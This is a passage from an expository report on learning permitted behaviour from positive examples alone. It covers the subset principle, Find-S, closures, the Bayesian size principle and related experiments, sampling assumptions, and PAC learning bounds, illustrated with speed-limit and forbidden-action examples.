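Such records can be very long. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) show that much less is enough. They attach a mark to each prefix of a string, including the empty one. The mark is the number of letters that can follow the prefix in some valid string, plus one if the prefix is itself a valid string. An alphabet of k letters requires at most k + 1 different marks.

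One of their examples has the same structure as the speed limits. The strings consist of zeros and ones, and each hypothesis either permits every string or forbids those that start with i ones, for some i. Suppose strings starting with 111 are forbidden. The valid string 110 then gets the marks 3, 3, 2, 3. The 2 comes after 11, where only a zero can follow. If every string were permitted, all four marks would be 3. Charikar and colleagues prove that whenever one concept is strictly smaller than another, some string in the smaller concept has different marks under the two. The learner therefore doesn't need tell-tales.

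The mark 2 gives information about strings outside the concept, even though it is attached to a valid string. This is clearer in a simpler scheme from the same paper, which marks each opening portion only as valid or invalid. Consider the class of targets that each forbid some finite set of strings, for which no fixed number of guesses suffices. Every forbidden string is the beginning of some longer permitted one, where it appears marked "invalid", so the positive examples also contain ordinary negative examples. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies a more explicit form of this help, in which the learner receives pairs of examples with different labels.

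*Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (2026) reduces the number of marks to two when every language is infinite, using one marking scheme for all classes. The proof uses transfinite recursion, a step-by-step construction that continues past infinity, so it shows that the scheme exists but gives no practical way to compute it. In all these schemes the marks depend on the target, and whoever writes them must already know where its boundary lies. An ordinary recording of careful driving has no such marks unless the driver explains aloud why the car isn't going faster.

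## Choosing the narrowest hypothesis that fits

A tell-tale set shows when a learner can safely guess a broad hypothesis. Linguists who study how children acquire grammar have relied on a simpler rule, the subset principle, under which the learner never guesses a hypothesis if a strictly smaller one also fits the examples. Robert Berwick set it out in *The Acquisition of Syntactic Knowledge* (1985), and in 1987 Kenneth Wexler and Rita Manzini built a theory of pronouns and reflexives on it. The rule helps because positive examples can refute a guess that is too narrow but not one that is too broad.

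In "Tom said that Bill hurt himself", "himself" has to mean Bill. The Japanese reflexive *zibun* can refer to somebody outside its own clause, so in the corresponding Japanese sentence it could also mean Tom. A child learning Japanese who starts with the narrow English rule will eventually hear a sentence that breaks it. But if a child learning English starts with the broad rule, everything that English speakers say will fit it. Wexler and Manzini therefore proposed that children start with the narrow rule. The order is reversed for ordinary pronouns, because a rule that stops "him" from referring to anybody within a certain part of the sentence permits less when that part is larger.

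This account requires the possible rules to be nested, with one always narrower than another, whatever the rest of the grammar is like. In *Language acquisition and the Subset Principle*, MacLaughlin (1995) reviewed evidence from English, Chinese, Korean, Danish and Icelandic and proposed a theory in which the rules for pronouns don't vary between languages. MacLaughlin concluded that nobody had yet substantiated the assumption underlying the principle.

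### Conservative learners

A learner is conservative if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. Lange and colleagues list conservativeness among the natural constraints on learners that theorists began to analyse systematically in the early 1990s.

A conservative learner that can identify every concept in its class never overgeneralizes, even temporarily. If it ever guessed a hypothesis strictly larger than the target, every later example would fit the guess, because all the examples come from the target. The learner would then have no reason to change its guess and would never identify the target.

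A conservative program can't withdraw a guess that fits every example, and this prevents it from identifying some classes that other programs can identify. The program in Angluin's theorem sometimes withdraws such a guess, because it has found another member of the tell-tale that is missing from the examples.

Caution and conservativeness together do not guarantee success either. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many actions is forbidden. No hypothesis here contains another, so the subset principle allows any that fits. A learner could guess that action 10 is forbidden, switch to 20 when it sees 10, then to 30, and so on. If action 7 is forbidden, this learner never guesses it. A learner also needs a rule that eventually reaches every possibility, such as "take the lowest-numbered unseen action". Gold's theorem still applies to learners that follow such a rule.

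### The most specific hypothesis in machine learning

Find-S, an algorithm in Mitchell's machine learning textbook, applies a version of the principle. It starts with the hypothesis that no day is positive and broadens it just enough to fit each positive example. After the first of Aldo's days, the hypothesis covers only that day. The second day differs only in humidity, so Find-S drops the condition on humidity. It ignores the third day, which is negative. The fourth differs in water temperature and forecast, so Find-S drops those conditions too, leaving "sunny and warm, with a strong wind". These are exactly the days that all six hypotheses in the version space agreed were positive.

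Find-S can ignore negative examples because its hypothesis always lies inside the target. Lecture slides from the AI & CV Lab at Seoul National University state that the final hypothesis will also fit the negative examples if the class contains the target and the examples are correct. Another set of slides, *Concept Learning*, criticizes Find-S because its output doesn't show whether it has found the concept or whether the data are inconsistent, and because it gives no reason for choosing a most specific hypothesis. The subset principle provides a reason, at least for a learner that depends on positive examples.

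The same method works with numbers. Suppose a delivery firm records the speed and load of its vans on safe trips. The learner assumes that the permitted combinations form a box, with a lowest and highest speed and a lowest and highest load. One van travels at 40 with 900 kg and another at 80 with 200 kg. The smallest box that fits runs from 40 to 80 in speed and from 200 to 900 kg in load. Any other box that fits must contain this one, so if the permitted region is a box, everything in the smallest one is permitted.

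### When several narrowest hypotheses compete

With boxes, there is always one hypothesis that fits the data and lies inside all the others that fit. This is the least hypothesis, and when it exists, it equals the closure. It exists for every sample if the class is closed under intersection, meaning that whenever hypotheses in the class share an example, their overlap is also in the class. The overlap of two boxes is a box, and the overlap of two speed limits is the lower limit.

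The forbidden-action class lacks this property. If one hypothesis forbids action 7 and another forbids action 8, their overlap forbids both, which no hypothesis in the class does. Suppose there are ten actions and the learner has seen actions 1 to 6. The subset principle excludes "nothing is forbidden" but leaves four hypotheses, none of which contains another. If the learner picks "only 7 is forbidden", it permits 8, 9 and 10 without having seen any of them, and one of those may be the forbidden action. This hypothesis is minimal, because no smaller one fits, but it isn't the least, because it doesn't lie inside the others. Guessing a minimal hypothesis keeps the learner from getting stuck on a guess that is too broad, but the learner may still permit something forbidden.

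Half-planes show the problem geometrically. A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. Given three positive points at the corners of a triangle, the learner can slide a line toward the triangle from any direction until it touches. Each direction gives a different minimal half-plane, so there are infinitely many. Their intersection is the triangle, or in general the convex hull of the data, which is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points. The hull is not a half-plane. Any half-plane that fits also covers an unlimited area outside the triangle, and the examples give no evidence about whether points there are positive.

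A proper learner's output must belong to the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) explain in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that when the closure is not in the class, such a learner must either include points outside the closure, and risk false positives, or leave out some positive examples it has seen. An improper learner can output the closure. Natarajan proved in 1987 that a proper learner that may never make a false positive needs a class closed under intersection, and conjectured that the same holds when occasional false positives are allowed. Ben-David and colleagues disproved the conjecture.

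The condition is needed again, however, if the learner must also be stable. Ben-David and colleagues call a learner stable if extra examples that fit its current hypothesis never change that hypothesis, a requirement that resembles conservativeness. They prove that a stable proper learner exists exactly when the closure of every sample belongs to the class and the class has finite VC dimension, a measure of richness that governs how many examples a learner needs.

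Sometimes there isn't even a minimal hypothesis. In another of their examples, every hypothesis contains 1, 2 and all the numbers from some starting point upwards. After seeing only 1 and 2, the learner could guess that the rest begins at 100, but a start at 101 also fits and is narrower, a start at 102 is narrower still, and so on without end. Taken literally, the subset principle rules out every guess. The class is still easy to identify, because the learner can wait for a number above 2 and from then on guess that the rest begins at the lowest such number seen so far.

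### Learners without memory

Janet Dean Fodor and William Sakas raised a more damaging objection in *The Subset Principle in syntax* (2005). Psychologists commonly assume that a child hears a sentence, adjusts the grammar if necessary and then forgets the sentence. For such a learner, "the examples seen so far" can only mean the current sentence. The narrowest language that contains a single sentence is usually tiny, so the child's guess would shrink again and again. In Fodor and Sakas's example, a child who hears "It's bedtime" would have to give up passives and other constructions learned from earlier sentences, because this sentence gives no evidence for them.

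The child can't just keep the old grammar and add to it, because if several minimal languages competed earlier, the old guess may contain sentences that are not in the target. Once a new sentence contradicts that guess, the child can't tell which parts of it rested on evidence and which came from an arbitrary choice. Keeping the whole guess risks overgeneralizing, but the child would lose real knowledge by dropping everything that the current sentence doesn't support.

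Where a least hypothesis always exists, the difficulty disappears. Any hypothesis that contains the examples also contains their closure, and the reverse holds because the closure contains the examples. So, for a sample S and a new example x:

- closure of (S and x) = closure of (closure of S, and x)

The learner can therefore discard S and keep only its current guess. It needs one number to update a speed limit (the highest speed so far) and four to update a box. *Learning in the limit with lattice-structured hypothesis spaces* (2012) develops this idea for languages. The learner translates each example into a grammar and keeps the least grammar that covers all of them. The paper shows that the classes learnable this way are exactly those with a learner that is conservative, always fits the data, ignores the order of the examples and never removes anything from its guess. These classes include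 Angluin's pattern languages.

It's doubtful that human languages form such a class, and Fodor and Sakas considered other remedies. In one, the child permanently crosses off every grammar that some sentence has refuted and always chooses a minimal one from the rest. This preserves the effect of past sentences without storing them, but the child must keep a record of a huge number of grammars and may have to refute many of them before reaching the right one. A single misheard sentence could also eliminate the true grammar for good. Fodor and Sakas found that every remedy they considered either severely slowed learning or placed severe demands on computation or memory.

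Limited memory also makes conservativeness more restrictive. In *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information*, Kötzing and Seidel (2020) studied learners that see one example at a time and store information only in their current internal state. These learners may use only finitely many states on any text. Requiring them to be conservative reduces what they can learn, but forbidding them to abandon a correct guess and return to it later does not.

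### Computing which hypothesis is narrower

To follow the subset principle, a learner has to know which hypotheses contain which others. *Learning concepts and their unions from positive data with refinement operators* (Ouchi, Okayama and colleagues, 2017) describes guessing a minimal concept as the standard strategy for identification from positive data, and points out that "minimal" refers to the sets themselves. A program works with descriptions of sets, and two descriptions can look very different even when one set contains the other. The comparison is trivial for speed limits, but no program can decide in every case whether one context-free grammar, a standard formalism for phrases nested inside phrases, generates everything that another does.

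Even when each comparison is possible, there may be too many of them. If a grammar consists of 30 yes-or-no settings, there are more than a billion grammars and more than 500 million billion pairs to compare. The child could avoid most of these comparisons by starting with all 30 settings at their narrower values. But this requires each setting to have a value that stays narrower however the others are set, and MacLaughlin questioned that kind of nesting.

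### Guesses that stay too narrow

A cautious learner may also settle on a hypothesis that is too narrow. After seeing speeds of 30, 45 and 52, it puts the speed limit at 52 although the true limit is 60. In Gold's setting the learner can correct this error, because a text must eventually include 60. Real drivers may never go that fast, and then the guess stays too low. The harm depends on which examples are missing, since a lack of hard braking matters far more than a lack of slightly higher speeds.

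Children don't seem to follow the principle strictly either, since those who say "goed" hold, for a time, a hypothesis that is too broad. A softer principle that makes smaller hypotheses more probable, without ruling out larger ones, allows for such errors.

### The guarantee, and what happens when the class is wrong

The strongest safety argument for caution is that a learner that permits only the closure never permits anything forbidden, provided that the class contains the true rule and every example is correct. This holds after every example, whatever order the examples come in and even if they are unrepresentative.

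A learner that permits an item outside the closure loses the guarantee, because some hypothesis that fits all the data forbids that item, and that hypothesis may be the true one. With half-planes or forbidden actions, the learner should therefore act on the closure even though the closure isn't a hypothesis in its class.

The guarantee fails if the class doesn't contain the true rule. Suppose that heavier vans must drive more slowly, so that speed plus a tenth of the load in kilograms may not exceed 130. Both recorded trips are safe, since 40 + 90 = 130 and 80 + 20 = 100. But the smallest box around them also permits a speed of 80 with a load of 900 kg, which comes to 170. The box combines the highest recorded speed with the heaviest recorded load, which would be right if the two limits were independent, but here the speed limit depends on the load.

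More safe trips make this worse. As the vans cover more of the permitted combinations, the box grows towards speeds from 0 to 130 and loads from 0 to 1,300 kg. The permitted combinations form a triangle that fills half of that box, and the rest is unsafe. The learner cannot detect the error from safe trips, because any finite set of them fits in some box.

In *Inductive Inference of an Approximate Concept from Positive Data*, Mukouchi (1994) studied learners whose target may lie outside the class, as often happens when scientists look for an unknown rule in experimental data. The learner's goal is to find a minimal concept in the class that contains the target. This approximation is reasonable for many purposes, but all of its errors are false positives. In the van example, the large box is this approximation.

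A learner that assumes less is less likely to be wrong about the class. But adding hypotheses to a class can only shrink the closure, because an item then has to satisfy more hypotheses. If the learner allows for every possible set of combinations, it can't be wrong about the class, but it permits only the two trips it has seen. As a middle course, it might assume only that the permitted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle is convex, so the guarantee holds, and the learner can permit the combinations on the line between the two trips, such as 60 with 550 kg.

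Alternatively, the learner might assume that if a trip is permitted, so is any trip that is no faster and no heavier, which is also true of the vans. It can then permit any trip at up to 40 with up to 900 kg, and any trip at up to 80 with up to 200 kg, but not 60 with 550 kg. If it makes both assumptions, it can permit everything that either one allows and more, such as 50 with 700 kg, and it still rejects 80 with 900 kg.

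## What never appears as evidence: the Bayesian size principle

A learner that permits only the closure gives the same answer after three demonstrations as after three thousand, if the highest speed in both sets is 52. This seems to waste information, because if 60 is permitted, three drivers might all happen to stay at or below 52, but three thousand probably wouldn't. A Bayesian learner can use this information by giving every hypothesis a probability and revising it after each example, so an example that rules out no hypothesis can still make a broad one less probable.

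### Why smaller hypotheses gain

The learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any examples. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, the probability of seeing the observed examples if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on how the examples arose. Tenenbaum (1999), in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, assumed that they are independent random draws from inside the concept, with every member equally likely. This is called strong sampling. If |h| is the number of items in hypothesis h, each example then has probability 1/|h|, so for n examples:

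- likelihood of h = (1/|h|)^n if h contains all the examples
- likelihood of h = 0 if it doesn't

Among the hypotheses that fit, smaller ones therefore become more probable relative to larger ones with every example, and this advantage grows exponentially. This is the size principle. The same calculation handles negative examples, because any hypothesis that contains one gets a likelihood of 0.

Suppose there are only ten speeds, 1 to 10, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the limit. A limit of 10 permits every speed. The learner sees three demonstrations, the fastest at speed 4. The seven limits from 4 to 10 still fit, and a limit of k has likelihood 1/k³, which is 1/64 for a limit of 4 and 1/1000 for a limit of 10. The seven likelihoods add up to about 0.0355, so a limit of 4 has probability 0.0156/0.0355, or about 0.44. After ten demonstrations with the same top speed, the probability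 is 0.89.

To judge whether speed 5 is permitted, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the limits that allow it:

| Examples with a top speed of 4 | The limit is 4 | Speed 5 is permitted | All speeds are permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, drawn from the permitted speeds | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 10, drawn from the permitted speeds | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| Any number, chosen without regard to the limit | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

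A small number of examples can outweigh even a strong prior. Each example multiplies the odds of a limit of 4 against a limit of 10 by 10/4, so a learner that initially favoured 10 by a thousand to one would favour 4 after eight examples.

No positive example can refute "everything is permitted", so its probability never reaches zero. But the learner can become almost sure that it is false. Gold's adversary could always prevent this by choosing the order of the examples. Horning proved in 1969 that random draws make a large class of grammars learnable from positive examples for this reason. The simple formula works only for hypotheses of finite size. It can't handle "no limit" on all whole numbers, because no random draw can make every whole number equally likely.

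The narrowest hypothesis that fits always has the highest likelihood, and the Bayesian learner converges on it as examples accumulate. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) therefore describes the size principle as a softer, statistical version of the subset principle. With few examples the two principles differ, and the Bayesian learner lacks the guarantee that comes with the closure. After three demonstrations, it assigns a probability above one half to speed 5 being permitted, and if it acts on that estimate it will sometimes break the limit.

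### Examples chosen without regard to the rule

The last row of the table describes weak sampling. Suppose an inspector picks speeds at random, looks each one up in the rule book and finds that 2, 3 and 4 are permitted. The inspector would have picked the same speeds whatever the limit was, so every limit that fits has the same likelihood, regardless of the size of the hypothesis. A limit of 4 has probability 1/7, however many permitted speeds up to 4 the inspector looks up. Only looking up a higher speed can change this probability, and the inspector must find at least one forbidden speed to establish that the limit is 4.

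Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) make the same point about a toy with many parts, some of which do something when touched. If somebody tries parts at random, without knowing which ones work, the results give no evidence for or against the parts that nobody tried. (A teacher who knows the toy and chooses what to show conveys more.)

The same three speeds have a closure of 1 to 4 whether they came from drivers or from the inspector, but the Bayesian probabilities differ. A learner that treats ten of the inspector's speeds as if drivers had produced them will be 89 percent sure of a limit for which it has almost no evidence.

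### How long an absence has to last

Linguists use the term "indirect negative evidence" for the absence of something that a learner might have expected. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, give the example of "donate". English speakers say "I donated a hat to the shop" but not "I donated the shop a hat", although "I gave the shop a hat" is fine. A child might learn this just from never hearing "donate" used that way.

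How long the learner must wait depends on how common the missing item would be if it were permitted. Suppose there are 100 actions, and a demonstrator picks among the permitted ones with equal probability. The demonstrator has not yet performed action 7. If all 100 actions are permitted, each demonstration misses action 7 with probability 0.99, and n demonstrations all miss it with probability 0.99^n. This probability first falls below 5 percent, a common threshold for calling a result surprising, at n = 299.

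The speed learner needs far less data. After 14 examples with a top speed of 4, the evidence favours a limit of 4 over a limit of 5 by more than 20 to 1. Lowering the limit from 5 to 4 removes a fifth of the permitted speeds. Forbidding one action in 100 removes only a hundredth of the permitted actions, so each demonstration favours the smaller hypothesis by a factor of 100/99.

After 299 demonstrations without action 7, the evidence favours the hypothesis that it is forbidden by about 20 to 1. A learner that gave this hypothesis a 1 percent chance beforehand should now give it about 17 percent, so it should still think action 7 is probably permitted. The calculation assumes that the learner had action 7 in mind from the start. If all 100 actions are permitted, about five of them will still be missing by chance after 299 demonstrations. It takes roughly 750 demonstrations for the chance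 that any action is missing to fall to 5 percent.

If people would choose an action with probability p when it is permitted, its absence becomes surprising after about 3/p demonstrations. For an action that people would choose one time in a million, that is about 3 million demonstrations. Ten thousand demonstrations without it shift the odds by only 1 percent, which leaves the learner's opinion almost unchanged from its prior. This is why, in Scholz's example, a child learns so little from never hearing "wombat" and "soliloquy" together.

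Many actions that matter for safety are rare in this way. Careful drivers almost never reverse along a motorway or cross a solid line to avoid a child. Crossing the line might well be permitted while reversing is not, but a large collection of ordinary journeys could easily contain neither.

### Whether people narrow their guesses

In Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, eight people saw numbers below 100 that a simple computer program accepted, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, but rated numbers that seemed related to 16, such as 8 or 17, slightly higher. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0.

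The four examples also fit "even numbers", so nothing had refuted that hypothesis. But there are about 50 even numbers in the range and only six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example favours the powers of two by a factor of about 8, and four favour them by about 4,800. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, no small and simple rule stood out, and the ratings fell gradually, dropping below one half about 2 or 3 beyond the highest and lowest examples.

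Tenenbaum compared these ratings with a model that used the size principle and averaged over 5,083 hypotheses. The model accounted for 91 percent of the variation. Without the size principle it accounted for 74 percent, and a learner that always chose the narrowest rule accounted for only 47 percent.

The size principle can't explain these results without a sensible prior. It favours "16, 8, 2 and 64 and nothing else" over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1, yet nobody in the experiment answered that way. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, a learner that gave every possible set the same prior would never generalize. People must consider such arbitrary sets very unlikely from the start. But "every action except number 7" is also an arbitrary set, so a learner with the same prior will be slow to suspect that a single action is prohibited.

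With continuous quantities, the model also predicts how far people should go beyond the examples. Suppose the concept is a range of healthy insulin levels and the n examples span a distance r. If the learner has no idea of the scale beforehand, the probability that the healthy range extends at least a further distance d past the highest example is:

- (r / (r + d))^(n − 1)

With two examples, this falls to one half at d = r, so a learner that accepts any point more likely than not to belong should add r at each end. With ten examples it should add 8 percent of r, and with fifty only 1.4 percent. In Tenenbaum's test, six people each completed 216 trials. In each trial they saw between 2 and 50 dots, which stood for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol, and drew the rectangle they thought the dots came from. They extended their rectangles further beyond the dots when the dots were more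 widely spread, and less far when there were more dots. A learner that assumed weak sampling would have added the same margin every time, and one that used the smallest rectangle containing the dots would have added none.

Xu and Tenenbaum found the same effect in word learning. They showed 22 adults pictures of objects with invented names and asked them to pick out others with the same name from a set of 24. After one example, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", the adults chose 76 percent of the objects that matched at a broader level, such as dogs of other breeds. After three similar examples, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16 percent. The second and third Dalmatians ruled out no meaning that the first hadn't, but if "fep" meant any dog, three Dalmatians in a row would be what Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence. When the three examples were more varied, such as three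 different breeds of dog, the figure rose to 91 percent.

Children aged three and four behaved similarly in two further experiments, each with 36 children. In the second, the experimenter named a single object three times for one group and named three similar objects once each for the other. The first group accepted 40 percent of the basic-level matches, and the second accepted 6 percent. The children therefore needed three separate examples to narrow the word's meaning, and hearing the word three times wasn't enough.

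### Whether people notice how the examples were chosen

If people are reasoning about random draws, they should stop narrowing their guesses when the examples aren't drawn from the concept. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested this with 15-month-olds in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*. An experimenter took three blue balls out of a box, squeezed each to make it squeak, and then gave the infant a yellow ball. Eighty percent of the infants squeezed the yellow ball when three quarters of the balls in the box were blue, compared with 33 percent when a quarter were blue.

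Drawing three blue balls in a row from a mostly blue box is unsurprising. The probability of drawing them at random from a mostly yellow box is only about 1 in 64, but the result is expected if the experimenter was picking out balls that squeak and only the blue ones do. After seeing just one blue ball drawn from the mostly yellow box, 82 percent of infants squeezed the yellow ball, and after seeing two, 47 percent did. In another version, the experimenter shook the mostly yellow box upside down until three blue balls fell out. The infants saw the same balls squeak, but the experimenter hadn't chosen them, and 76 percent squeezed the yellow ball.

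The results rule out the idea that infants always assume weak sampling. They don't show whether infants start by assuming strong sampling or work out the sampling process from what they see, since both accounts predict much the same behaviour. The model allows only three hypotheses about which balls squeak (the blue ones, the yellow ones or all of them), and Davis and Marcus (2014) criticize its choice of hypotheses in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*.

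Older children make a similar distinction with words. In a follow-up that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, a teacher either named three similar objects or named one and asked the child to find two more, with a sticker for getting both right. The children who had to find objects chose ones that looked like the first, so they had nearly the same examples as the other group, but they extended the word more broadly. This was the right inference, because they had picked two of the examples themselves without knowing what the word meant.

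Hsu and Griffiths tested whether learners treat a missing sentence form as evidence. They taught 22 adults a small artificial language in which word order depended on the verb. One verb appeared 18 times in one order, six times in a second order that was labelled ungrammatical, and never in a third. Half the participants heard the grammatical sentences from a speaker who was always correct and the ungrammatical ones from a child who was always wrong. The other half saw the same sentences as a quiz, in which they guessed whether each was grammatical and were then told the answer. The first group overwhelmingly judged the third order ungrammatical, while most of the quiz group judged it grammatical. Two more experiments, with 50 and 80 adults, produced the same pattern, and one of them used contractions instead of verbs.

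The test is imperfect because even the participants who listened to the speaker received negative examples. When Hsu and Griffiths removed these examples in a further experiment, the difference remained but was only marginally significant.

### People who don't assume strong sampling

These experiments mostly show what people do when the situation suggests strong sampling. Tenenbaum told participants in the rectangle study that the dots were random examples. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, point out that earlier studies often gave such hints and reported only averages over participants. They looked at individuals and found that most behaved as if some examples were strongly sampled and others weakly, in proportions that varied widely.

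Their model gives each example a probability θ of being a real draw from the concept. If X is the set of all items, the likelihood of one example under a hypothesis that contains it is:

- (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|

This is strong sampling when θ = 1 and weak sampling when θ = 0. In the speed example, a learner with θ = 0.5 assigns a probability of 0.32 to a limit of 4 after three demonstrations and 0.75 after ten, compared with 0.44 and 0.89 under strong sampling.

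This caution is often sensible. Navarro and colleagues imagine somebody learning how strong beer is from four Australian beers, two of them the same brand. All four are close to 4.6 percent alcohol, but they are not independent draws from the world's beers, so a Belgian beer at 8.5 percent shouldn't be surprising. Similarly, a thousand recorded car journeys by one commuter on one road contain much less information about what is permitted than a thousand by different people in different places.

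Telling people how the examples were chosen doesn't make them all follow the size principle either. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when strong sampling was explicit, but not consistently. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, told 184 adults that certain animals shared a property and asked how likely it was that a whole category, such as all mammals, had it. One group believed that somebody had chosen the animals to show the variety of living things with the property, and the other believed that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. People generalized less when they thought the examples were chosen deliberately, with an average rating of 4.33 out of 7 compared with 5.23 in the other group.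 If somebody trying to show variety picks only rabbits, raccoons and squirrels, the property probably doesn't extend to whales. Yet about 30 percent of the first group made little or no distinction between similar animals like these and a varied set such as dogs, rats and whales.

### Other reasons for not doing something

A more serious problem for safety is that the size principle assumes demonstrators would use every permitted action equally often. Real demonstrators avoid many permitted actions because those actions are expensive, uncomfortable or unnecessary. Gweon and colleagues note that someone may choose one group of objects over another because they prefer it, can reach it more easily, or were told to.

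In the artificial language experiment, most participants who had taken the quiz judged the missing word order grammatical, but they used it only 20 percent of the time when Hsu and Griffiths asked them to describe scenes with that verb. Anyone trying to learn the language from these participants would have underestimated what they considered correct.

The learner can account for this by replacing the size of a hypothesis with the share of behaviour that falls inside it. Suppose drivers who were free to choose any of the ten speeds would go faster than 4 only 1 percent of the time. Ten demonstrations with a top speed of 4 then favour a limit of 4 over a limit of 10 by a factor of only 1.1. If the learner assumes drivers use all speeds equally often, it calculates a factor of about 9,500 from the same data.

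If demonstrators would never choose an action even if it were allowed, its absence is no evidence that it is forbidden, however many demonstrations there are. A learner that wrongly expects to see the action once in every 100 demonstrations if it is allowed will favour the hypothesis that it is forbidden by about 23,000 to 1 after 1,000 demonstrations without it. This mistake makes the learner too strict, which is dangerous if the missing action is hard braking.

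More demonstrations of the same kind can't correct this mistake. If an action never occurs in the recordings, the learner can't tell whether it is prohibited or people just don't want to do it. To tell, the learner needs to know how often people would perform the action if it were permitted, and it has to get that information elsewhere, for example by watching the same drivers on a road where the rule is known not to apply.

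## How many positive examples approximate learning needs

Unlike a Bayesian learner, a PAC learner doesn't need to know how often people would perform each permitted action. Items come from a fixed probability distribution that the learner may know nothing about. In return, the learner only has to be approximately right, and it is allowed to fail outright if it gets an unlucky set of examples.

The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it misclassifies the next item drawn. The learner must find a hypothesis with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. A class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, the same number of examples is enough for every target in the class and every distribution.

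### From two labels to one

In ordinary PAC learning, the learner sees random items, each correctly labeled positive or negative. Whether a class is learnable depends only on its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of items that hypotheses in the class can label in every possible way. Speed limits have a VC dimension of 1, because a limit can permit or forbid 60, but no limit forbids 45 while permitting 60. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, and boxes in the plane have 4. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample will probably rule out every hypothesis whose error exceeds ε, so the learner can output any hypothesis that fits all the labels. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough.

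In the positive-only version, the examples are random permitted items, but the error is still the chance of misclassifying any random item, permitted or forbidden. Fitting the examples is no longer enough. The rule "everything is permitted" fits any sample, but if 30 percent of randomly drawn items are forbidden, its error stays at 30 percent however many examples the learner sees.

A learner can avoid this by outputting the closure, which never includes a forbidden item. Its only errors are permitted items that it leaves out. With speed limits, this means guessing the highest speed seen so far. Consider the fastest 5 percent of lawful driving. If even one example comes from this part, the guess leaves out at most 5 percent of lawful driving. All n examples miss this part with probability 0.95^n. For a general ε, the learner fails with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than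 δ once

- n ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

For 5 percent error with 95 percent confidence, this gives 60 examples. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent increases the number to only 139, but cutting the error to one in a million, at 95 percent confidence, increases it to 3 million.

The same argument works for the delivery vans if the permitted combinations of speed and load form a box. We can mark off a strip along each of its four sides so that each strip contains 1.25 percent of the safe trips. If the sample includes a trip from every strip, the smallest box around the sample leaves out at most 5 percent of the safe trips. The learner needs (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, or 351 for the same accuracy and confidence.

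These numbers apply only if the examples are typical of the permitted items that the learner will later judge. If every demonstration takes place in a town, the learner may reject most lawful driving on motorways, though it still won't accept anything unlawful.

For other classes, the closure can be much more complicated than any single hypothesis, because it is an intersection of many. So the VC dimension that matters is that of the class of all finite intersections of hypotheses. Suppose this is a finite number d. A large enough sample will then probably refute every intersection that leaves out more than ε of the permitted items. The closure contains the whole sample, so it survives, and it must therefore be accurate. The number of examples needed is at most a constant times

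- (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The condition is also necessary. A class is PAC learnable from positive examples, by a learner that may output any set, exactly when the class of all finite intersections of its members has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues credit this result to a 1989 thesis by Mihály Geréb-Graus.

### One forbidden action among infinitely many

Suppose a class contains every rule that forbids exactly one of infinitely many actions. Its VC dimension is 1, because a rule can forbid either of two actions, or neither, but not both. The class is therefore learnable from positive and negative examples. But intersections of these rules can forbid any finite set of actions, so they can label any finite set in every possible way, and their VC dimension is infinite.

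Positive examples aren't enough. Suppose a learner must have an error of at most 10 percent after seeing 1,000 of them, and one of a million actions, chosen at random, is forbidden. The forbidden action makes up half of everything that turns up, and the other 999,999 share the remaining half equally. The learner sees at most 1,000 different permitted actions and has no information about which of the rest is forbidden. To keep its error within 10 percent, it must reject the forbidden action and no more than a fifth of the permitted ones. Its chance of doing so is about 20 percent.

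No number of positive examples is enough, because a learner with more examples fails in the same way on a larger set of actions. If the learner received both positive and negative examples, five examples in total would have a 97 percent chance of including the forbidden action.

Each of the report's two small examples therefore has the opposite fate under exact identification and under PAC learning:

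| Class | Identifiable in the limit from a text | PAC learnable from positive examples |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, including "no limit" | No | Yes |
| Exactly one of infinitely many actions is forbidden | Yes | No |
| At most one of infinitely many actions is forbidden | No | No |

A learner that takes the highest speed seen so far as the speed limit will never be right if there is no limit, but its guess will soon cover nearly all the speeds at which people drive. Another learner might look for the one forbidden action by always guessing the lowest-numbered action it hasn't seen. If the forbidden action is number 700,000, this learner will eventually be right, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

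The proof that the one-forbidden-action class is unlearnable relies on a distribution in which the forbidden action appears half the time. If it appeared one time in a million, a learner that permitted everything would easily meet the 10 percent target. But the positive examples look the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which case it is in.

Half-planes fail for the same reason. Given a thousand points on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them and leave the other 999 on the permitted side, so the points are like a thousand actions of which any one may be forbidden. A class's one-centred star number is the largest number of items for which the class has a rule permitting all of them and, for each item, a rule forbidding only that one. Hanneke and colleagues report that it equals the VC dimension of the smallest intersection-closed class containing the original.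 It is 1 for speed limits, 4 for boxes, and infinite for half-planes and for the forbidden action. So the practical question about a set of possible safety rules is how many actions could each be the only one forbidden.

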